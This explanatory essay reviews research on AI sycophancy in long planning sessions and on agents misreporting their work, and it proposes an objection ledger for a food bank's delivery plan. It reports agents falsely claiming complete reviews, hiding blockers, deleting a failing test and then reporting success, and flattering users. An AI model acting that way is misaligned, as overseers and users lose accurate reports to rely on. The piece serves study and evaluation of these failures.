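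The chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it drew people away from their first inclination. The final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 0.81 standard deviations apart with a chat, compared with 1.03 without one. On tasks with a correct answer, errors also shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

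When the researchers made the chatbot sycophantic by telling it to make participants feel confident in the way they were leaning, 77% of the considerations it raised supported them, and the benefit disappeared. Their choices were still no more extreme than without a chat. The ordinary version helped most when it raised more opposing points and objective facts.

After talking to the ordinary chatbot, participants were more confident that they had made the best decision, both on tasks with a correct answer and on those without one. Some of this was justified, because their answers had improved. They did not become significantly more confident that the right answer lay on the side they had first leaned towards. A rise in confidence can therefore come from useful advice as well as from flattery, and it probably feels much the same to the user either way.

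### Why the results differ

Conlon and Schwardmann compared advice with no advice, while Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval. An assistant that mentions a few drawbacks could help a person judge better than they would alone and still leave them more certain than a frank critic would.

The amount of new information also varied. In the number game, an example that fitted a narrow guess gave the participant no information about whether the rule was broader. In the decision tasks, more than a third of what the chatbot said supported the opposite conclusion, and it could often work out the answer. A model can also draw on a large public record about a well-known conspiracy theory. The food bank's assistant has no such record of what these clients want, so on that question it may do little more than restate the coordinator's own opinion in better prose.

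Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect some flattery and discount it, which would explain why a slanted adviser still helps. People who used AI at least weekly benefited more, as this explanation predicts. But the explanation fits poorly with the finding that people saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased, and the researchers describe their analysis of mechanisms as exploratory.

An experiment that measures average choices could also show a clear benefit while missing the people who go badly wrong. Chandra and colleagues' warned users mostly did well with a chatbot that supported them 62% of the time, which resembles one that flatters in about a quarter of its replies and gives balanced ones otherwise. But a few more of them ended up convinced of the false claim than with an impartial chatbot. The results are therefore compatible, and a coordinator who has used assistants for years shouldn't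 assume that an average benefit applies to a particular plan.

The findings also apply to newer models. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including leading ones from September 2026. All of them raised more supporting points than opposing ones. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, but the researchers found no significant trend since 2024.

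### From three minutes to 40 turns

These experiments were all much shorter than an afternoon of planning. The number game had three rounds, and the discussions of personal conflicts had eight turns. They show that a few replies can change how sure people feel, but not whether the effect would grow, level off or reverse over a longer session.

In the number game, users of the default model gained 5.4 points of confidence between the first round and the third. At that rate, 40 turns would add about 105 points on a scale that stops at 100, so confidence must level off in longer sessions. People also get bored, sleep on an idea or mention it to a friend, which may limit the rise. On the other hand, a long session gives the user time to become attached to the plan, and some models become more sycophantic as the context grows.

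Unlike participants in the short experiments, coordinators also build the plan they are judging. In the study of a flu lockdown plan described earlier, students who had imagined the plan failing became more confident again when they wrote solutions. A refinement session repeats that step many times. The coordinator writes an answer to each objection, sees the assistant turn it into a polished paragraph, and may feel that the problem is solved.

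The existing records of long conversations come from people for whom something had already gone wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of chatbot messages ascribed grand significance to the user. The chatbots often rephrased what the user had said and extended it into a larger claim. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed about 390,000 messages and classed 28.6% of the chatbots' messages and 15.3% of the users' as endorsing a delusion. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs significantly better than one that left out the chatbot's influence on the user.

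These logs suggest that mutual reinforcement can happen in real conversations as well as in simulations. They are weak evidence of how strong it would be for a food bank coordinator, because many of the delusions were about sentient chatbots or mystical theories, and the logs include no comparable group of users who stayed level-headed. A coordinator's budget, hall and trustees can also interrupt the reinforcement.

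Longer experiments are possible. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) includes a three-week study, but the paper examines how sycophantic AI changes people's approach to close relationships. To measure the effect on planning, researchers could randomly assign people to short or long sessions, ask how confident they were at several points, and have independent experts look for faults in the finished plans. If confidence rose faster than the plans improved, the extra confidence would be unearned.

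The coordinator can do a rough version of this alone. Before the session, they could write down how likely they think the scheme is to work and what would change their mind. If their estimate has risen from 50% to 90% by turn 40, they can look for what justified the increase, such as a call to the insurer or a corrected clash in the rota. If most of the increase came from the assistant agreeing that the plan was now stronger, they should lower their estimate back towards 50%.

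## Whether the final summary matches what was done

The trustees were not in the conversation, so most of what they know about the testing comes from the closing summary. Suppose it includes the line "We checked the volunteers' insurance, timed the longest route and confirmed that every client can book." The transcript supports only the last of these claims. A volunteer did go through the client list, but the coordinator only promised to ring the insurer, and the assistant guessed the driving time.

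### What counts as an overclaim

The best measurements of overclaims come from agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own by opening files, running commands and using other tools. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines an overclaim as a final response that asserts an action, or a level of completion, that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. An agent that does half the job and says so has not overclaimed. But "we checked the insurance" is an overclaim if nobody checked, even if the volunteers' policies do cover deliveries.

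If a final summary says "We checked the insurance" when nobody did, a reader can refute it from the transcript alone, because the claim is about the session. An ordinary factual error, such as "Car insurance always covers volunteer deliveries", is about the world, so somebody has to read the policies to find out that it's wrong.

Smyth and colleagues' prompts expressed no opinion that an agent could echo, so sycophantic agreement with the user can't explain the overclaims they found. In a refinement session, sycophancy and overclaiming can occur together, because a coordinator who plainly hopes the plan is finished may get a summary that calls it finished.

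A lie requires intent, and a transcript rarely settles what a model intended, if it intended anything. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a case that comes close to showing intent. An agent updating a program's tests wrote in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then wrote "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick in its summary. This doesn't show that the agent aimed to deceive, since it may write cheerful summaries whatever has happened. The summary would mislead the trustees either way, which is a good reason to define overclaims without reference to intent.

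### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues' test suite, OverclaimBench, gives an agent a folder of files and asks for a review. The five tasks are writing a planning brief from a software team's backlog, vetting a set of mathematical proofs, auditing the security of a billing service, reviewing the configuration of a computer network, and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release. The files in each task fit within every model's context limit, so an agent that skipped some did not do so for lack of space. The prompt also asks the agent to report how it scoped its review.

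Each of twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, which left 1,140 runs. The researchers used the log of tool calls to determine which files each agent had touched. A file counts as touched if at least one line that appears nowhere else in the folder entered the agent's context. A keyword search that returns one such line from a long file is therefore enough, though seeing only the file's name is not.

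This measure is deliberately lenient, because an agent may have a good reason to search a file instead of reading it all. An agent fails only if it leaves at least one file completely unread. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines.

Agents left the review incomplete in 774 runs, or 67.9%. A separate model read each agent's report alongside the list of untouched files. In 52.8% of the incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review. In another 27.5%, it didn't disclose the gap but made no explicit false claim. Smyth and colleagues classify both kinds of report as misleading, a total of 80.4% of incomplete runs. The agent admitted the gap in the remaining 19.6%. Only the false claims are overclaims in the strict sense, and they occurred in 35.9% of all runs.

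The models misled in different ways, as a selection of them shows. The last three columns give shares of each model's incomplete runs.

| Model | Incomplete runs | False claim of completeness | Gap undisclosed | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 of 100 | 56% | 40% | 4% |
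| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 of 100 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Fable 5 touched every file more often than any other model, but when it skipped files, its summary usually contained a false claim that it had read everything. Grok-4.6's summaries seldom contained a false claim and mostly omitted whether it had read every file. Grok-4.6 would rate far above Opus 5 on false claims alone, but readers of Opus 5's incomplete reviews were more likely to learn that something was missing.

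Each folder also contained one to four planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file, a ratio of about 1.8. The cause seems to be incomplete reading, since agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and 1.8% of the others. The ratio is rough because it pools tasks of different difficulty.

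Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed 76.8% of the defects, more than any other group. Many of these admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were especially hard to spot. An honest report can therefore accompany a very poor review, but it gives the reader a reason to ask for the missing work, which a false claim of completeness does not.

Reading more files did not make the reports more honest. In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required or forbade six of the models to delegate parts of the work to subagents (additional agents that work for the first one). Requiring subagents raised the share of runs that touched every file. But of the reviews that were still incomplete, 50.3% contained a false claim of completeness, and 83% to 100% were misleading, depending on the model. More capable models within a family did not disclose their gaps any more than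 weaker ones did.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is responsible. If the people or programs that grade a model's work see mainly the final report, a report that admits a gap may get a lower grade than one that claims completeness. They did not test this. They note that OpenAI traced false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and then added training on impossible tasks that rewarded admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

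The percentages don't measure how often AI reports are false in general. The researchers made the tasks long and tedious because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have worsened that model's results. The benchmark also has only five tasks. OverclaimBench is strong evidence that leading agents will misreport unfinished work without any pressure to do so, but weak evidence of how often they do it elsewhere.

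### Reports from real programming sessions

Records of real work give a better idea than designed tests of how often agents' reports are unfaithful. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which programmers worked with agents on their own projects. It compared 435 of the agents' work reports with the records of the work and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). A claim was unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not support part of it. This is broader than an overclaim, because it includes wrong explanations as well as claims about work that nobody did. Multiple problems were common, and 57 reports had three or more.

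To find out what goes wrong, Yang and colleagues examined a separate set of 339 claims that an agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. They sorted the claims into four categories, and a few claims fell into more than one.

| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | Reporting "Done" after sending a change to the wrong place |
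| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Reporting 14 items on a to-do list that had 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Presenting one possible cause of a silent audio player as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Calling a new release "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a check of the old one |

These shares cover only problems that somebody noticed, and a user is more likely to notice that a program still crashes than that an explanation is shaky. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of the claims that nobody challenged.

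Some overstatements accompanied real work. In one session, an agent rebuilt a plug-in that had been hanging at startup and ran a test that passed in 19 milliseconds. It assured the user that the plug-in should now start normally. The test had used a stand-in for the real program, and the plug-in hung again as soon as the user tried it. Yang and colleagues counted 56 claims of this type, in which the agent presents a real but limited check as proof of a larger result. In another 110, the agent claimed that something was complete when an identifiable part was missing. After a challenge, fixing the problem took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user.

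The 2% figure in Zhang's study and the 37% figure measure different things. Zhang counted only severe misrepresentations of success, in 8,600 sessions that came partly from the same collection. An agent that miscounts a to-do list has made an unfaithful claim, but few people would call it severe. Together, the studies suggest that small inaccuracies are common and serious ones are rare, though a small inaccuracy can still matter if someone bases a decision on it.

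Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, a detector that gives GPT-6 Astra a report, the record of the work that preceded it, and guidance based on the four categories. On a test of 2,356 claims, it reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%, which is the average of its F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. The same model scored 80.42% when the researchers simply asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The model caught 87% of the unfaithful claims with FaithDetector and 60% with the simple question. Roughly one in eleven of the claims it flagged with FaithDetector was actually faithful, compared with one in five with the simple question. The scores depend on the researchers' own labels, which may share some of the detector's mistakes.

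Some automatic checks are less reliable. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check agents' claims against their logs. In a sample of 99 claims, the model accepted 67%, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36%. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. The researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

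### What a summary leaves out

A summary can also mislead even when every sentence in it is true. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' closing reports with their logs in 5,115 sessions, also from SWE-chat, so their results are not independent of Yang and colleagues'. The average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. Some omissions are unavoidable, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But another model that read only the report could reconstruct little of what the agent had done, with an average F1 of 0.20. Reports were almost as incomplete when the programmer later left the agent's work alone as when the programmer had to change it, so an incomplete report was a weak sign that the work would need changes.

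The researchers also asked whether reports describe the original plan when the work has departed from it. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running a command, and calculated:

repair index = share of the report's steps found in order in the plan − share found in order in the log

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but stops after the edit. It then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive index means the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the logged work.

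Reports did not generally favour the plan, and the median index was zero. But the index rose as the work departed further from the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The formula itself produces some of that rise. The index can be positive only when the agent skips or reorders planned steps, because otherwise any sequence that the report shares with the plan also appears in the log. The study doesn't separate this effect from a real tendency to report the plan, so the finding is suggestive at best.

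This kind of drift would be easy to miss at the food bank. If the coordinator and the assistant agree at turn 8 to survey clients but never do it, a summary at turn 40 could describe the survey as part of how they developed the plan.

OpenAI has reported a related problem in GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Its overview, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), says both models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the models more often failed to mention something that had blocked them, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the problem under "Blocker Deception", though leaving out an obstacle does not by itself show intent.

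The effect of the instructions is encouraging because anyone can write an instruction. Before the assistant writes the summary, the coordinator could ask it to list everything it couldn't check. It is unknown whether that works as well for a delivery plan as for a missing file. The added instructions are also part of Codex, so someone who uses the same model in another program may not get the benefit.

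### From unread files to unexamined objections

None of these studies looked at a summary of objections. The closest task is OverclaimBench's planning brief, in which the agent turns a backlog into a plan. OverclaimBench checked which files the agent had opened, but not how it assessed them.

A false claim to have opened a file is easier to prove than a false claim to have considered an objection, because only opening the file leaves an entry in the log. If an assistant writes in its summary that the risk of spoiled food was considered, the transcript may contain an afternoon's discussion of refrigeration or one line about cool bags, and the claim would be true in either case. Even if the transcript contains nothing about the risk, the assistant could have weighed it in reasoning that the coordinator never saw.

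Counting an objection as considered if anybody replied to it is much like using the generous definition of a touched file. The food bank's session would score 12 out of 12 by that standard, but the score would show as little about how thoroughly the objections were examined as one line of a file shows about the rest. "Tested" is a stronger word and easier to check, because a test should have a method and a result. If the summary gives 50 minutes for the longest route, a trustee can ask who drove it and when.

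A claim that the session answered "all" objections is even harder to check. Smyth and colleagues could list the files an agent had missed, but nobody has a list of every possible objection. Readers can check the transcript to see whether the session answered all 12 objections, but not whether it answered every objection there is, so the broader claim is harder to contradict and less useful to the trustees.

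Yang and colleagues' categories apply to planning sessions better than their percentages do. A summary can list "drivers recruited" when the only step taken was a message asking for volunteers. "Every client can book" may be true only of the clients with phones, which leaves out the other 11. A summary can also cite a check of version 4 as support for version 19, just as the health check of an old release was cited as support for a new one.

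This could happen more or less often in planning than in programming. Coding agents work unattended for long stretches, and the programmer returns to a report on dozens of actions. A coordinator is present at every turn, and in a conversation without tools the assistant has little unseen work to misreport. But a program that doesn't work usually fails soon after somebody runs it. In Yang and colleagues' cases, a user's challenge exposed the false claim, and a food bank may get no comparable signal until the deliveries begin.

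### Reading the conversation instead

Nobody has to trust the summary, since the whole conversation is there to read. This is a better safeguard than programmers have, because the transcript is in plain language, the coordinator wrote half the messages, and a false statement such as "insurance confirmed" can be checked in a minute by searching for "insurer". For a short session with a few objections, rereading the conversation is probably the best method.

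Checking the summary against the session works less well after 40 turns. The 57 pages of successive plans would take about two hours to read at an ordinary pace, not counting the discussion. Research on people who oversee agents suggests that few would read it all. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe interviews with 17 developers who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb. They also describe a small study in which engineers paid less attention as a task went on. In another set of studies they cite, participants found the agents' logs cumbersome to check, and an interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

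The coordinator is also a poor judge of the summary. Someone who remembers meaning to ring the insurer may read "insurance confirmed" without questioning it, and by turn 40 is already more confident than the evidence justifies. The trustees are more likely to notice an error but would need the transcript, and a volunteer may not want to share a conversation that names clients or complains about a trustee.

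The transcript does not prove that anything happened outside the conversation. If the coordinator typed "I timed the route and it's fine" without having done so, a summary that repeats this will match the transcript and still be false. A trustee who wants to rely on the route time needs the date of the drive, the driver's name and the time it took.

A partial check is more realistic than a full reading. A trustee could pick the three statements that matter most to the vote and ask the coordinator to show where the conversation supports each one. The coordinator could also paste the transcript and the summary into a new chat and ask for any claims that the transcript does not support. A similar plain question in Yang and colleagues' comparison found 60% of the unfaithful claims in programmers' reports, so considerable doubt would remain even if the chat flagged nothing. Any claim it did flag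 would come with a passage to look up, which is much quicker than reading 57 pages.

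## How an assistant could record and report the objections examined

The trustees would have less to reconstruct from the transcript if the coordinator and the assistant had recorded what happened to each objection as they dealt with it. An objection ledger lists each objection, how it was examined, the result and the version of the plan concerned. It can be a table in an ordinary document. Two formal tools help in designing one: eliminative argumentation, which engineers use to track doubts about a system, and argumentation frameworks, which logicians use to work out which claims remain acceptable after a dispute.

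### Removing reasons for doubt

Engineers in some industries write an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe or has some other property. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), propose judging such an argument by the reasons for doubt that it removes. They call these reasons defeaters and distinguish three kinds:

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim.
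- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence.
- An undercutting defeater describes circumstances in which the evidence is sound but the conclusion may still be false.

Suppose someone argues that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. The claim is rebutted if Tweety is a penguin, the evidence is undermined if Tweety is a bat, and the step from being a bird to flying is undercut if Tweety belongs to a flying species but is too young to fly. At the food bank, a thermometer reading might support the claim that milk stays cold on the longest route. Warm milk at the end of another trip would rebut the claim, and a faulty thermometer would undermine the reading. Testing on a cold day in March would undercut the step from the reading to the claim, because the reading could be accurate and the milk could still spoil in July.

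Goodenough and colleagues write confidence in a claim as i|n, read as "i out of n", where n is the number of defeaters identified and i is the number eliminated. They stress that this is neither a fraction nor the probability that the claim is true. Their example is the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguity, and the logs show no user errors. But there are still six detailed doubts. The experts may have reviewed an old design or followed a poor process. The logs may be inaccurate, or cover too few trials, atypical users or atypical conditions. The engineers have dealt with all but the last two, so their confidence is 4|6.

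On this view, a successful test is evidence for a plan only if it removes a particular doubt. A spreadsheet showing that the food bank's costs are below the grant removes only the doubt about money.

The keypad argument also includes a step from "we have dealt with every design error we identified" to "the design won't cause errors". Goodenough and colleagues attach an undercutting defeater to that step, which is that somebody may have failed to identify a relevant error. The food bank's closing sentence relies on the same step, so its ledger needs a note about who looked for objections and who didn't. Nobody can completely rule out having missed something. The engineers accept that and stop looking when they can think of no further credible doubts.

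The count has serious problems. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, a NASA report, points out that it treats unequal doubts as equal. Suppose there are two doubts about software test results: the testers may have used the wrong version of the software, or a random memory error may have corrupted the report. Removing either doubt gives 1|2, although the first is far more serious. The count also depends on how people divide up their doubts. In one example Graydon recounts, the same evidence for the same claim scores 1|2 or 3|4, depending on how the analyst divides up the program. A later proposal treats 8 out of 10 as greater confidence than 4 out of 5, so an analyst could gain confidence by splitting every doubt in half.

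Goodenough and colleagues advise people to look at the doubts that remain, and assume developers won't pad the list with trivial ones. Graydon replies that honest analysts can still divide the same doubts differently. Doubts might be similar enough in practice for the count to be useful, but Graydon found no study that tested this.

The count also omits doubts that nobody identified. If the participants raised one objection and answered it, the session would score 1|1, the highest possible confidence. It would look better than a session whose participants searched harder, raising 12 objections and answering eight.

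The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, whose notation the engineers borrowed, avoided part of this problem by using the number as a rank. Cohen put tests in order, starting with the one most likely to expose a false claim, and each test included all the earlier ones. Passing the fourth test was therefore always better than passing only the third. The coordinator can't arrange 12 objections this way, but can list the most serious ones first and leave out the score.

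### Working out which argument stands

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gives a method for deciding which arguments to accept when some attack others. A framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. The cautious method starts by accepting every argument that nothing attacks. It then adds any argument whose attackers are all attacked by accepted arguments, and repeats this step until nothing more can be added. The final set is the grounded extension.

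The dispute about phones at the food bank contains four arguments:

- P: The plan gets food to every client.
- O: Clients without phones cannot book.
- R: Support workers can book for them, so they will get their deliveries.
- C: Since version 15, clients must also answer a text message on the morning of the delivery.

O attacks P, R attacks O, and C attacks R. If nobody has thought of C, nothing attacks R, so the method accepts R. R attacks O, the only attacker of P, so the method also accepts P and the plan stands.

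Adding C reverses the result. Let F(S) be the set of arguments that S defends, meaning that S attacks all their attackers. Starting from the empty set ∅:

F(∅) = {C}

F({C}) = {C, O}

F({C, O}) = {C, O}

Nothing attacks C, so the method accepts it. C attacks R, the only argument against O, so the method also accepts the objection, O. The method leaves P out because no accepted argument attacks O. If version 20 exempted clients without phones from the text message, that reply would attack C, and the method would accept R and P again.

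One person might argue that clients want deliveries because they dislike waiting, and another that clients prefer the queue because they like the company there. If each argument attacks the other and there is no other evidence, the cautious method accepts neither. The ledger should list such an objection as open, even if the coordinator spoke last.

Dung's method can show that an objection with a reply is still unanswered, but it doesn't take the content of the arguments into account. The reply "That won't be a problem" counts against O as much as a volunteer's check of the client list. The last word wins, and in a refinement session it may belong to whoever insists longest. Prakken's *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* adds some of the missing content. It allows attacks on an argument's conclusion, its premises or the step between them, which correspond to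 the three kinds of defeater, and it uses preferences between arguments to help decide which attacks succeed. The coordinator would still have to judge which reply is better supported. A ledger should therefore separate replies that rest on a check from replies that are only arguments.

### What each entry contains

An entry needs seven fields. The table fills them in for the phone objection as it stood at version 4.

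| Field | What it records | Entry at version 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The objection in its original words | "Clients without a phone cannot book." |
| Raised by | The person or assistant, and the turn | Assistant, turn 2 |
| Parts affected | Parts of the plan that the objection concerns or the answer relies on | Booking, and any step that needs a client to use a phone |
| Method | How somebody examined it, and what would have counted against the plan | A volunteer goes through the client list; the plan fails if any client has no way to book |
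| Evidence | Where a reader can find the proof | Marked copy of the client list, with the volunteer's name and the date |
| Result | What the examination found | 11 clients have no phone; support workers will book for nine, and two get a standing delivery |
| Version | The version examined | 4 |

The original wording matters because objections tend to become milder as they are restated. If the entry later reads "some clients may benefit from extra support with booking", a trustee can compare it with the original. Recording who raised each objection shows where the search for objections was incomplete. If they all came from the coordinator and one assistant, the trustees know that nobody asked the staff at the queue.

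The evidence field should give a reader more to check than someone's word. Graydon describes David Schum's analysis of witness testimony, which separates three doubts: whether witnesses believe what they report, whether their belief matches what they observed, and whether they observed it correctly. All three apply to a driver's report that the longest route took 50 minutes. Start and finish times recorded by a phone would remove most of the doubt.

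Developers of AI systems for other kinds of documents have worked out similar rules. *FilingLoop* (2026), which concerns agents that review and revise company disclosures, gives each comment one of three statuses: resolved, unresolved (somebody can act on it now) or awaiting information from the company. A reply that promises a later revision does not count as proof of the revision. Likewise, the coordinator's promise to ring the insurer is not proof of the call. *FilingLoop* also requires that a missing fact not delay corrections somebody could already make. While waiting for the insurer, the coordinator can still delete "insurance confirmed" from the plan.

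The ledger should also keep objections that the coordinator rejected. *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections* (2026) requires a record, with reasons, for every objection, including those the system decides not to act on. Otherwise a reader can't tell a rejected objection from one that nobody raised.

### When a revision reopens an entry

The most important rule is that an entry reopens when a revision changes any part of the plan that the entry lists. Its result then no longer counts until somebody has examined the objection again for the new version. The old result stays in the ledger, marked with the version of the plan it applied to.

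This rule works only if each entry lists everything its answer relies on. If the phone entry had listed only the booking form, the text message in version 15 would not have reopened it, because the form had not changed. The entry has to include the assumption that clients never need a phone after booking. Changes outside the plan can matter too. An entry whose answer relies on six drivers should reopen when one moves away.

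Outdated statements are common in documents that people or models keep revising. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 case study of instructions for AI agents, found that 12 of 51 defects were outdated references to a task tracker. It also warns that fixes can cause new defects, and that a single inspector's blind spots persist from round to round. So before writing the closing report, the coordinator should check every entry against the final version, even those that no revision seems to have touched.

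Some entries will be reopened unnecessarily. For example, a change to the rota might reopen five entries but affect only one. The coordinator can close each of the other four with a sentence explaining why the change makes no difference.

### The food bank's 12 objections

The coordinator could fill in a ledger for version 19 like this, starting with the entries that need work. This example shortens some fields, and a dash means nobody gave an answer for any version.

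| Objection | Raised by | Parts affected | Examination and result | Version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' insurance may not cover deliveries | Assistant | Drivers, start date | Coordinator promised to ring the insurer but has not done so | – | Open |
| Clients without phones cannot book | Assistant | Booking, any step that needs a phone | Volunteer checked the client list and all 11 had a way to book; version 15 added a text that clients must answer | 4 | Outdated |
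| Drivers may not finish their rounds | Coordinator | Slots, rota | Every driver agreed to a three-hour window; version 14 cut it to one hour | 6 | Outdated |
| Six drivers can serve only about 60 households | Assistant | Rota, number of clients | No reply; the plan now covers 110 | – | Dropped |
| Support workers may forget to tell clients about a delivery | Assistant | Booking | Coordinator said it would not be a problem, and the assistant agreed | – | Dropped |
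| Chilled food may spoil | Assistant | Packing, routes | Assistant suggested cool bags; nobody took a temperature | 5 | Argued only |
| The longest route may not fit its slot | Coordinator | Routes, slots | Assistant estimated 50 minutes; nobody drove it | 16 | Argued only |
| Volunteers may drop out in winter | Coordinator | Rota | Assistant added a paragraph about thanking them | 9 | Argued only |
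| One driver may have two routes at once | Assistant | Rota | Spreadsheet compared the rota with drivers' stated hours; no clashes | 19 | Checked |
| The cost may exceed the grant | Coordinator | Budget | Spreadsheet compared suppliers' quotes with the grant letter; within the limit | 18 | Checked |
| The hall's only fridge may be too small | Coordinator | Packing, number of clients | Volunteer packed a full day's chilled food into it; it fitted | 17 | Checked |
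| A full load may be too heavy for a car | Assistant | Packing, routes | Volunteer weighed a load; below the limit in every car's handbook | 17 | Checked |

Four objections have passed a check against evidence from outside the conversation, and no later revision has affected those results. Three have been answered only with an argument. Two more had answers that revisions have made out of date. The coordinator and the assistant dropped another two without answering them, and one is still open.

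### The closing report

The ledger supports a report like this:

> The coordinator and one assistant raised 12 objections to this plan. Nobody asked the clients or the staff at the queue for theirs. Five need work before a vote. We do not know whether volunteers' insurance covers deliveries, because nobody has rung the insurer. Eleven clients without phones can book but cannot answer the text message that the plan now requires. Drivers agreed to three-hour rounds, but the plan gives them one hour. The assistant warned that six drivers can serve about 60 households, and the plan has 110. We also have no plan for when support workers forget to tell clients about a delivery. We discussed three more objections but checked none of them: whether chilled food stays cold, whether the longest route fits its slot, and whether volunteers will keep driving in winter. We checked the other four and found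 that the rota has no clashes, the cost is within the grant, the fridge is big enough and no car is overloaded.

An assistant could also describe the same session by saying "This plan has been tested against all objections." That implies that all 12 objections received a test that still holds, and that there were no others to raise. The ledger records such a test for only four objections and gives no evidence that there were no others. A trustee who reads the longer report knows what further information to ask for, and the coordinator could get some of it in an afternoon by ringing the insurer and asking the drivers about the shorter rounds.

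A score of 4|12 would be accurate but much less useful. It would be the same if the insurance were settled instead of the fridge, even though a small fridge is only a nuisance and uninsured drivers could stop the scheme.

### Evidence from a study of rivers

In *HydroMind*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent investigate four open questions about modelling rivers, including how to use information about water released from a reservoir. The agent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and made all the research decisions itself. It worked on each question in three setups: with its ordinary tools, with extra modelling tools that saved every run, and with those tools plus a procedure that required it to write a research design before running any model and record every change to the design.

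The researchers recalculated every comparison the agent claimed to have found, and read its code to see whether it had compared the right things.

| Arrangement | Claims | Claims that did not hold | Claims with a statistical test, interval or decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 23 | 7 (30%) | 48% |
| Extra modelling tools | 20 | 4 (20%) | 53% |
| Modelling tools and research procedure | 41 | 2 (5%) | 83% |

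In all 13 failed claims, the reported difference could have been random variation. With the research procedure, the agent wrote down acceptance criteria for all four questions before it saw the final results. For example, one method had to beat another by a statistically significant margin of at least 0.01 on a standard accuracy score. The agent never set criteria in advance under the other two arrangements.

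The modelling tools preserved the code and settings behind every claim, but they barely changed how many claims had statistical support and did not make the agent more careful about interpreting its results. A ledger could have the same weakness if its method field only describes what somebody did. The field should also include a pass mark that the coordinator sets before the check, such as milk staying below eight degrees.

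The fall from 20% to 5% exaggerates the improvement. No claim failed under any arrangement on two of the four questions, and the agent made 22 claims about those questions with the procedure, compared with 8 before. On the other two questions, failures fell from 4 of 12 claims (33%) to 2 of 19 (11%), but these numbers are small. The procedure also changed much more than the acceptance criteria, so the study can't show how much the criteria contributed.

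Both remaining failures were claims about the reservoir. The criterion for that question covered whether the water entering and leaving the model balanced, but not how much better a new model had to be. The failures would make sense if criteria improve only the claims they cover. Fang and colleagues developed the tools they tested and used only one language model, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

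### Supplying the missing evidence

An empty evidence field is useful if it prompts someone to look for the evidence. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, gave Qwen3-32B small tables with one missing value that could change the answer. The model had instructions that missing meant unknown, and it could look up the value with a single call. In 33 of 512 responses, it gave a definite answer without looking up the value.

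Bronder then continued each of those 33 conversations from the same point with three different lookup replies. The model withdrew its answer every time the reply gave evidence against it, and kept its answer every time the reply gave supporting evidence or no information. The replies differed by a single character, so the evidence caused the withdrawals rather than the extra turn. The coordinator will probably achieve more by giving the assistant the insurer's letter than by asking it to think again about insurance.

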